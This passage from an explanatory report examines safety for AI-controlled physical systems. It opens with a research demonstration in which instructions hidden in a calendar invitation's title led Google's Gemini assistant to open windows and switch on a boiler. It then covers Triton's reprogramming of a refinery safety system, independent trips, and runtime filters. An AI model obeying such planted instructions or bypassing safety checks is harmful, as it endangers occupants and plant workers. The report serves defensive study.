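Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) gave the clearest demonstration on a consumer product, using real household equipment. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user later thanked the assistant, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

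Google had tried to keep the assistant's functions separate. The part that read the calendar couldn't control the home, but it passed its output to a central model that could, so the injected text reached that model as ordinary output.

Nassi and colleagues used their own accounts to record 14 scenarios on video, three of which involved household equipment. The videos show that the attack was possible on a working product, but not how often it would succeed against strangers. The invitation also had to reach the user's calendar, which depends on the account's settings.

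They told Google in February 2025. Google says it has since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter link handling, and software that detects injected instructions, and that it tested these measures internally.

The researchers estimated how much a set of defences would reduce the risk. For each attack, they scored six factors from 0 to 3, such as the expertise and equipment needed, and averaged the scores. With defences, the average was 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack counts as "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would have raised the risk rating for opened windows from medium to high. The researchers judged the reduction rather than measuring it, and small changes in scoring could alter the result.

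### Language model or physical coupling?

Three surveys from 2026 disagree somewhat about where the main weakness lies. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures come from a mismatch between language models and control systems, and that neither language-model faults nor traditional control-system flaws explain enough of the failures on their own. A plan can make sense in words but ignore friction or timing, an action that is safe in one physical state can be dangerous in another, and a series of safe steps can lead to an unsafe result.

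Feng and colleagues also want designers to consider software and hardware together. They note that a filter on harmful language doesn't check whether a robot can carry out a movement safely, and they propose checking both the meaning of each plan and whether it stays within physical limits.

Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, put more weight on whether the data can be trusted. Detecting fakes is often too slow to protect a control loop. One method, which checks a recording for the faint hum of the power grid, needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, while a protective relay may work on a four-millisecond cycle. Hatami and colleagues therefore favour records of where data came from and checks against physics, with detectors in a supporting role.

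The experiments suggest that the wrong decision and the harm often have different causes. Samarakoon's models failed on photographs with no machine attached, so a connection to machinery can't explain those errors. That connection does determine whether an error puts fruit in the wrong basket or causes a collision. Preventing a language model from obeying stray notes would not protect other networks from patterned objects. Perfect physical limits would not have stopped the assistant from opening a window, since windows are meant to open.

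### What input and permission defences leave uncovered

**Separating data from instructions** would stop the planted request in the maintenance report, but not a false statement. If the report contains a false forecast that demand will double tomorrow, the model can treat it purely as information and still raise the setpoint. In Nagaraja's trials, a false warning about a leaking fridge stopped the robot from putting any food away, and in nine trials out of ten the robot achieved neither its own task nor the attacker's goal.

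Some robots also have to follow instructions from strangers. A self-driving car, for example, should obey a road worker's sign even though it cannot verify who the worker is. Burbano and colleagues argue that checking identities works only in closed settings such as a household, and that elsewhere the system has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

**Limiting permissions** reduces the harm from a successful attack. If the model can set the tank level only between 0.8 and 1.2 m, an attacker can't trick it into choosing 1.4 m, but could still trick it into choosing 1.2 m when that level is harmful. A model with permission to change gains could also destabilise the loop while staying within its allowed range. Attackers can also combine permissions, as in the calendar attack. Asking a person to confirm each sensitive action helps, but Hatami and colleagues warn that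 convincing fakes can fool the person too.

**Cross-checking sensors** works best against attacks on one kind of sensor. A pattern that fools the camera does not affect a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank. But Choi and colleagues cite successful attacks on vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor, so using more than one kind does not guarantee protection. The check also has to finish before the command takes effect.

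More accurate sensing doesn't help when the scene is real. A second camera would confirm the text on the sign, the open drawer and the robot's starting position. The error is in how the model uses that information, and it may be visible only in the command.

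## Independent safety systems and how they fail

A float switch fixed in the water tank at 1.8 m can cut the pump's power without relying on the controller's commands, its software or the level gauge. A runaway pump raises the water from 1.0 m to the switch in 400 seconds, so the switch stops it 100 seconds before the tank would overflow. The switch works whether an intruder has rewritten the PLC, the gauge has slipped or a language model has followed a planted instruction.

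The switch has to break the pump's electrical circuit directly. If it only sent a signal to the PLC, a compromised PLC could keep the pump running.

### Protection that bypasses the controller

The simplest protective devices contain no electronics. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring, and a mechanical stop keeps an arm or a valve from moving past a certain point. The tank could have an overflow pipe just below the rim. The pipe would have to carry the pump's full output of 0.03 m³/s, in case the town was drawing no water, and discharge it somewhere harmless. Nobody can reprogram these devices, although they can corrode, jam or clog.

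A hard-wired interlock uses switches and wires to make one action depend on another. For example, opening a machine's guard can break the circuit that powers its motor. Protective relays protect equipment from electrical faults, but many are programmable, and an intruder could misuse one, as engineers did in the Aurora test.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and handles hazards that take several measurements or a calculation to recognise. Designers usually make it trip (shut the process down) when a wire breaks or the power fails, so that these common faults don't leave the plant unprotected.

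A trip only helps if the plant has a safe state. After the switch stops the pump at 1.8 m, the town drains the tank in 30 minutes, so someone has to restore the supply before then. An aircraft in flight can't stop. A trip also covers only the hazard its designers had in mind. The float switch does nothing when the pump fails to start, and it would not stop an intruder who could do harm by holding the water at 1.7 m.

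Lowering the switch to 1.5 m would leave 250 seconds before an overflow, but ordinary changes in level would trip it more often. Frequent false trips tempt staff to move or disable the device. At Taum Sauk, staff raised the backup probes for this reason.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade safety functions using two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. A safety function is the chain of equipment, from sensor to actuator, that deals with one hazard. Its safety integrity level (SIL) sets the maximum allowed probability that it will fail when needed.

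| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

These figures apply to functions the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions used more often or constantly, the standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour.

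The tank's trip consists of the float switch, its wiring and a contactor, the heavy switch that carries the pump's current. Suppose this chain develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, so that the fault rate λ is 0.01 a year. Staff test it every year (T = 1) and repair any fault they find. The probability of a hidden fault is close to zero just after a test and about 0.01 just before the next one. On average,

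failure probability per demand ≈ λT / 2 = 0.005

which is within SIL 2. Testing every two years would double it to 0.01, the boundary with SIL 1.

A demand is an occasion when the trip has to act. If the pump runs away once every ten years,

overflows per year = demands per year × failure probability per demand = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005

or one overflow in 2,000 years. An owner who tolerates one in 1,000 years would accept this design.

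This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at random. But a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The standards therefore set requirements for how developers specify, write and test software, and these requirements become stricter at higher levels.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 0.0005 overflows a year holds only under several conditions:

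- **The demand rate is right.** If a new learned controller makes the pump run away once a year instead of once in ten years, overflows become ten times as frequent with the same trip.
- **The annual test finds every fault.** If staff lift the float by hand but never check that the contactor opens, a jammed contactor can stay hidden for years.
- **A working trip acts in time.** A switch above the lowest point of the rim would not prevent an overflow, however reliable it was.
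- **The cause of the demand does not affect the trip.** Only then is the trip as likely to work during a demand as on any other day.

An intruder who can reach both the PLC and the trip violates the condition of independence. They can disable the trip and then run the pump at full power, so the trip's probability of failure on that demand is close to 1 instead of 0.005. If such an attack happened once in 100 years,

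overflows per year = (0.1 × 0.005) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.0105

which is 21 times the original figure. A trip ten times as reliable would cut the random part to 0.00005 but leave the intruder's 0.01 unchanged. Keeping intruders away from the trip would help far more. If they could only control the pump, the trip would stop 199 out of 200 of their attacks.

The rate of one attack in 100 years is only an illustration, and nobody has good data to replace it. A switch's past failures predict its future ones fairly well, but the rate of attacks depends on who wants to damage the plant and what they can do. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a security assessment of each SIS, which can find weaknesses but can't supply a dependable attack rate for the formula.

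### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders gained access to both the control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts had identified the refinery as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the workstation that engineers used to program the SIS. They had also gained access to the distributed control system but did not use it to disturb the process. With access to both systems, they might have been able to create a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it.

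The attackers' malware, Triton, could read and rewrite the programs in the safety instrumented system (SIS) controllers, according to TechTarget's *Triton framework used in industrial control attacks*. As a physical defence, the controllers accept new programs only when someone has turned a key to the "program" position, Cisco explains. At the refinery, staff had left several keys in a position that allowed access.

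The plant shut down in June, and staff blamed a mechanical problem in the safety system. The intruders remained in the network, and investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown in August. The security company FireEye, quoted by CircleID (2017), found that some of the safety system's controllers had entered a failed safe state while the intruders were reprogramming them, and that this state automatically stopped the process. These controllers run the same program on several processors and compare the copies, and the intruders' changes had made that comparison fail.

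The resulting outage stopped operations for more than a week according to MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks, but for several days according to a US government advisory reproduced by Vulners.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, working with others, designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. This could have damaged the plant and injured people nearby. Fortune (2022) adds that the refinery's work involved sulphur, which brings a risk of explosion.

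No court has tested these allegations. However, intruders who only wanted to stop production could probably have done so from the control system, without the longer work of reprogramming the SIS. Their persistence is therefore good evidence that they wanted the ability to cause physical damage, though they may have meant to keep it in reserve.

Triton confirms that one group can reach both a plant's controller and its SIS. It also suggests that an SIS does not always fail under attack, since this one shut the refinery down safely. But the shutdowns resulted from the intruders' mistake, and a more careful attack might have gone unnoticed until the refinery needed its SIS. Staff also misread the warning they got from the June shutdown.

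The group later researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the company that owned them. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the group was still active and that attackers could design similar malware for other safety systems.

### What a trip shares with the controller

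The refinery's safety instrumented system (SIS) was separate, but an engineer's workstation could reprogram it, and the intruders could reach that workstation from the rest of the network. When a single event disables several protections, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and it can happen without an intruder.

Suppose the tank has two complete trips, either of which can stop the pump, and each fails on 0.005 of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of demands. Now suppose a tenth of each trip's failures have a shared cause, such as the same deposits on the floats or the same maintenance mistake. Both then fail on about 0.0005 of demands, 20 times as often. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause, here a tenth, the beta factor. It can affect how often both trips fail more than the reliability of either trip does.

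The table gives some parts that a trip might share with the tank's controller.

| Shared part | How one failure defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | It reads 0.3 m low, so a trip at 1.8 m never acts | A float switch at 1.8 m |
| Network | Heavy traffic delays both the controller's stop command and the trip signal | Direct wiring from the switch to the contactor |
| Power supply | A fault freezes the PLC while the pump runs and disables a trip that needs power to act | A trip that acts when it loses power |
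| Contactor | Its contacts weld together, so neither the PLC nor the switch can stop the pump | A second contactor in the same circuit |
| Engineering workstation | An intruder uses it to rewrite both programs | A separate workstation, and a key that blocks changes |

Keeping the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from the control system costs money and makes some work harder. Operators want SIS readings on their normal screens, and engineers find it convenient to maintain both systems from one computer. A one-way gateway can send the readings to the operators' screens, but engineers still need a way to load new programs, and any device they move between the systems can transfer malware.

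Copies of the same device also share weaknesses. An intruder who knows how to rewrite one safety controller can probably rewrite three identical ones. The float switch and the overflow pipe share far fewer weaknesses, since nothing that corrupts a program can block a pipe.

### Therac-25

In the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, the software that controlled the beam also provided most of the protection against it. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had removed many of the hardware interlocks used in earlier models, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains how two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

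The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a target. On 21 March 1986, the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and the routine that set the beam missed any changes made during that time. Another part of the program registered the change and moved the equipment into position for electrons. The software did not check for this mismatch, so the patient received the stronger beam directly.

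The prescription was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, which then read low. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. The same fault gave another patient an overdose on 11 April, and he died three weeks later.

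An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students used the machine, because they edited the settings in unusual ways. It harmed nobody because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. Since the same error killed patients on the Therac-25, the comparison is unusually strong evidence for separate protection.

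AECL's risk figures made the danger harder to recognise. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified a switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns three months later, the hospital's physicist ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks. Any such calculation left out the software, which they think may have mattered more than the other factors combined.

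The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that nobody could find every fault in the software and that software alone could not ensure safety. It insisted on a hardware interlock for the moving equipment. AECL also added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information on how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Software can still have a place in a safety system. The SIS at the Saudi refinery was programmable, and its software detected the fault. The mistake in the Therac-25 was to let the same program create the hazard and act as the main protection against it. In *The Therac-25*, a later review of the case, Leveson warns that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

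### Learned components in safety functions

The best argument for using a learned model in a safety function is that some hazards are too complicated for a switch to detect. A float switch can detect water at 1.8 m, but no simple sensor can reliably tell a stack of boxes from a person stepping out from behind it. A laser scanner that stops a forklift whenever anything is close would keep stopping it in a narrow aisle, and the staff might disable it.

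Even an imperfect model could prevent many injuries. Suppose a forklift driver fails to notice someone in the truck's path once a month. A learned brake that detects 95% of these people would cut collisions from 12 a year to 0.6. The benefit would disappear if the driver came to rely on the brake and failed to notice 20 times as many people.

It is difficult to show that a model detects 95% or 99.5% of people. If a safety function fails on 0.5% of demands, the chance that it passes 600 independent tests in a row is about 5%. Passing 600 tests is therefore reasonable evidence that its failure probability is below 0.5%, but only if the tests resemble the conditions in which it will be used. A model that misses people in reflective jackets may miss them every time, and 600 tests without such jackets would not reveal this. Retraining the model can introduce new failures, so most of the testing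 has to be repeated.

Evidence is harder still to gather for functions in constant use, where SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To support that figure to the same standard, a company would need about three million hours without a failure, or roughly 340 trucks running continuously for a year.

A learned safety function can also share weaknesses with a learned controller. If engineers trained both on the same images, a scene that makes the controller drive towards a person may also make the safety function miss that person. A patterned object could fool both. Language models add the risk that someone plants instructions in their input, and CISA and its partners advise against using these models for safety decisions.

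A cautious design lets the model add stops but never cancel one. A conventional scanner still stops the truck at very short range, and the camera system can stop it earlier. If the model fails, the driver still has the scanner's protection. However, a truck that brakes suddenly can drop its load, and someone could cause extra stops deliberately. This design also doesn't help where no conventional sensor can detect the hazard.

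### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. The tank's float switch would count as a conventional safety function, even if a language model ran the pump.

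TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

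The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory machines, forklifts and many robots, but mostly leaves cars and aircraft to other laws.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before they are sold, as the European Parliament's summary explains. The same rule applies to machines with such systems built in. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers models that stay fixed after training, which can still miss a person in an unfamiliar jacket.

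Several other requirements bear directly on compromised or drifting controllers:

- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.
- The machine must record changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.
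- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.

The rule on settings would apply to an AI agent that changes a controller's gains, and the rule on malicious attempts could cover patterned objects and misleading signs. The regulation sets goals but does not specify how a manufacturer should test whether a new gain is safe or how many attacks a camera must resist. Those details will depend largely on the technical standards that manufacturers use to meet the goals.

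The EU's AI Act would have required AI safety components in machines to meet detailed rules for high-risk AI, in addition to the requirements of the separate Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of this direct overlap. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the Machinery Regulation itself will still apply from 20 January 2027.

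Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, call the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. Moving machinery out of the AI Act's requirements for AI in products did not by itself create the delay, because the same amendment postponed those requirements to 2 August 2028. The larger risk is that the Commission finishes late or leaves something out.

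Ståhl and Romani also imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring software-based safety systems for self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. But that data is only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority asks, so this provision gives the driver no right to it.

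The 2026 amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems will face the new requirements. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An AI brake clearly qualifies, but a learned controller that runs a pump to save energy is harder to classify. According to the amendment's introduction, systems intended only for automation or better performance have no safety function, yet the controller's failure could still flood the site.

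## Runtime filters and backup controllers

A float switch lets a controller do anything until the water reaches 1.8 m, then cuts the pump's power. A runtime filter is software that intervenes earlier and less drastically. It checks each command before the pump receives it and replaces any that would take the plant out of a defined safe region. The controller otherwise works normally.

Engineers can then verify the filter instead of the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet achievable, which makes checks during operation a practical complement to testing. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a more complex controller does not make the filter harder to verify. Engineers also don't have to verify the filter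 again when the controller changes, so a company could retrain a neural network every week and keep the same filter. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It aims to combine the safety of a simple controller with the features of a complex one (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025).

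A Simplex system has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. Suppose a neural network runs the tank's pump, the backup switches the pump off, and the water must stay below 1.8 m. Every second, the system goes through four steps:

1. The network reads the gauge and proposes a pump flow.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the tank and pump one second later if the pump follows that command.
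3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the water below 1.8 m from the predicted state.
4. If it could, the monitor passes on the network's command. Otherwise, it passes on the backup's.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup controller can still succeed. Every command that passes the check keeps the machine in this region, as does every command from the backup. A safe option therefore remains, whatever the network outputs.

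### Why the switch comes early

If the pump stopped instantly, the monitor could wait until the water had almost reached the 1.8 m limit. But if the pump takes a minute to run down from full flow, it still delivers more than the town draws for the first 40 seconds. The water rises another 4 cm in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 1.76 m. If the pump were running at half flow, the water would rise only 2.5 mm further, so the network could safely bring the water closer to the limit.

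The difference is larger for fast machines. A car travelling at speed v with a maximum braking deceleration of b needs v²/2b to stop, which is 40 m for a car doing 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s². If that car is 30 m from a wall, it has not yet hit anything, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking. A monitor that checks ten times a second must also allow for the 2 m the car travels between checks.

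Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to find the recoverable region. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which leaves the monitor little to compute. But the calculation is difficult for complicated machines and often covers only part of the true region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from each predicted state and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car being parked or an aircraft flying in a circle. Simulation works better for complicated machines, though its predictions become less accurate further into the future. If the monitor finds no safe path at some step, the machine can still follow the last path that passed the check.

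If the safe region is smaller than necessary, the backup takes over too soon. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by giving a mobile robot several backups and computing the region for its current situation. The robot, whose main controller had learned by imitating examples, stayed safe when they injected faults. They tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot.

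The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it switches back as soon as the state looks safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators. Waiting for a clear safety margin prevents this but leaves the backup in control for longer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, in which the backup sends limited information to the advanced controller to reduce unnecessary switches.

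### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, then require

dh/dt ≥ −a h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and a is a positive constant. The margin h can shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never reaches zero.

For the tank, let x now be the full depth of the water and u the pump's full flow. With a limit of 1.8 m, h = 1.8 − x. The town draws 0.01 m³/s and the floor area is 10 m², so the water rises at (u − 0.01)/10 metres per second, and h falls at the same rate. With a = 0.001 per second, the condition becomes

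−(u − 0.01)/10 ≥ −0.001 (1.8 − x)

Multiplying both sides by −10 reverses the inequality and gives

u ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 (1.8 − x)

At 1.5 m, the filter allows 0.013 m³/s. If the network commands 0.03, the filter reduces the command to 0.013, but it passes a command of 0.012 unchanged. In machines with several actuators, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

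The constant a sets how early the filter intervenes. The table gives the largest flow it allows, in m³/s.

| Depth of water | a = 0.001 per second | a = 0.01 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.018 | 0.030 (the pump's maximum) |
| 1.5 m | 0.013 | 0.030 (the pump's maximum) |
| 1.7 m | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 1.8 m | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With a = 0.001, the filter slows the refill from 0.5 to 1.0 m, which takes about eight minutes instead of just over four. This is a false intervention, because full pump power is harmless when the tank is a quarter full. With a = 0.01, the filter doesn't slow the refill, but it allows full power up to 1.6 m, which leaves less time to recover if something else goes wrong.

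### Rate limits and shields

A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change. If the pump's flow can rise by at most 0.001 m³/s each second, going from normal flow to full power takes 20 seconds. The limit protects machinery from sudden jolts but delays an overflow by only 10 seconds. If it also applied to decreases, it would slow an emergency stop, so engineers may need to exempt the backup controller.

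For software that learns by trial and error, shields do a similar job to barrier functions. A shield checks each action against a formally stated rule and replaces those that could break it. Suppose the software chooses between off, half power and full power once a minute. At 1.7 m, full power would raise the water to 1.82 m, so the shield blocks it but allows half power, which would raise the water only to 1.73 m. The software can then experiment on a real tank without flooding the site. But software trained only behind a shield may never learn to avoid the limit by itself.

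Some developers also train a neural network to act as the barrier function, because barrier functions for complicated machines are hard to write by hand. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that such a network is not guaranteed to be correct until someone verifies it.

### Two filters on the F-16

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

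Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the advanced controller. The system uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. Its backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The system continuously predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground.

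The record of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is the best evidence that a runtime filter can prevent deaths. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, they would be good evidence of a failure rate below 0.2% in the conditions tested. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. A figure below 100% is plausible because the system is designed to stay off during landings, at low speed and when equipment it relies on has failed.

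The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study done to set the timing, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers then counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. Pilots can select smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

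A more recent filter has flown on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test flight software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used barrier-function theory to blend the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is almost 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. On five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

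Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits, but the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter intervened fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards it. A stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this technology, so independent tests would be valuable. The filter is designed to work with AI controllers too, but a human flew these tests. A neural network could produce faster or stranger commands than a pilot would.

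### Filters on learned robot controllers

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that moves a robot arm. Depth sensors build a map of the occupied space around the arm. The software uses the map to calculate a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. It then applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm and any object the arm is holding.

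The team tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles in the way. They compared it with an earlier filter, VLSA, which protects only the arm's working end from the one obstacle it is most likely to hit. Each row covers 1,600 attempts.

| Method | Finished the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
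| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

Filtering improved the overall completion rate because collisions often ruin a task. VLPSA caused a third as many collisions as VLSA but finished fewer tasks, so the better choice depends on how much damage a collision does. Although the overall rate rose, VLPSA lowered the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks that varied the object to pick up. The arm sometimes tried to grasp something that the filter would not let it touch, or needed a longer detour than the model had planned. Wilkinson and colleagues call some of these failures unnecessary but don't give a rate.

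In theory, the filter should have prevented every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the remaining 8.8% to obstacles the sensors never detected, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in how the simulator handles contact. They also ran the filter on a real arm that moved a banana to a bowl while a person and a ball got in the way. The arm avoided both in the trials shown. This is good evidence that the filter can run fast enough on real equipment, but little evidence of how often it fails.

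Filters that learn which limits to enforce are less reliable so far. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters to follow safety rules written in plain language. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks when the filters had only images and text instead of the obstacles' exact positions.

These filters enforce only the limits that someone has specified. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) distinguishes violations of a formal limit, which shields usually guard against, from mistakes about meaning. The simulated robot that brought a toddler a knife could have done so without touching any obstacle. To stop it, a filter would have needed a rule about knives and children and the ability to recognise both.

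### When the gauge is wrong

Suppose the tank's gauge has drifted and reads 0.3 m low. The filter then uses x − 0.3 where it should use x, and allows

u ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 (2.1 − x)

When the true level reaches the 1.8 m limit, the gauge reads 1.5 m and the filter still allows 0.013 m³/s. At the 2.0 m rim it allows 0.011 m³/s, a litre a second more than the town draws. If a faulty controller keeps commanding full power from a true level of 1.0 m, the tank overflows after 40 minutes, even though every command the pump received passed the check. With a = 0.01, it overflows in under nine minutes, about 20 seconds later than with no filter. The mathematics is correct, but it guarantees only that the gauge reading never exceeds 1.8 m.

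If engineers know that the error will never exceed 0.3 m, they can subtract that amount from the margin:

u ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 (1.5 − reading)

The true level then stays below 1.8 m even with the bad gauge. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cites work on "measurement-robust" barrier functions, which apply this idea to more complicated systems. When the gauge is accurate, however, the filter holds the water below 1.5 m, so the tank loses three cubic metres of usable storage, enough to supply the town for five minutes.

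The allowance works only while the gauge's error stays within it. If a gauge keeps drifting, its error will eventually exceed any fixed allowance unless staff recalibrate it, and an intruder can introduce an error larger than the allowance. As with a residual monitor, a separate gauge makes the filter safer.

### Wrong models and limited actuators

The tank's filter also assumes that the town always draws 0.01 m³/s. If demand halves at night, a controller that uses all the flow the filter allows will overflow the tank in about 24 minutes, even with a perfect gauge. The overshoots on the X-62 had a similar cause. Singletary and colleagues had assumed that the aircraft responds to load commands more simply than it does. They suggest using a more detailed model or setting the command limit below the true limit.

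A robust filter assumes the worst case. For the tank, that means no demand at all, so the rule becomes

u ≤ 0.01 (1.8 − x)

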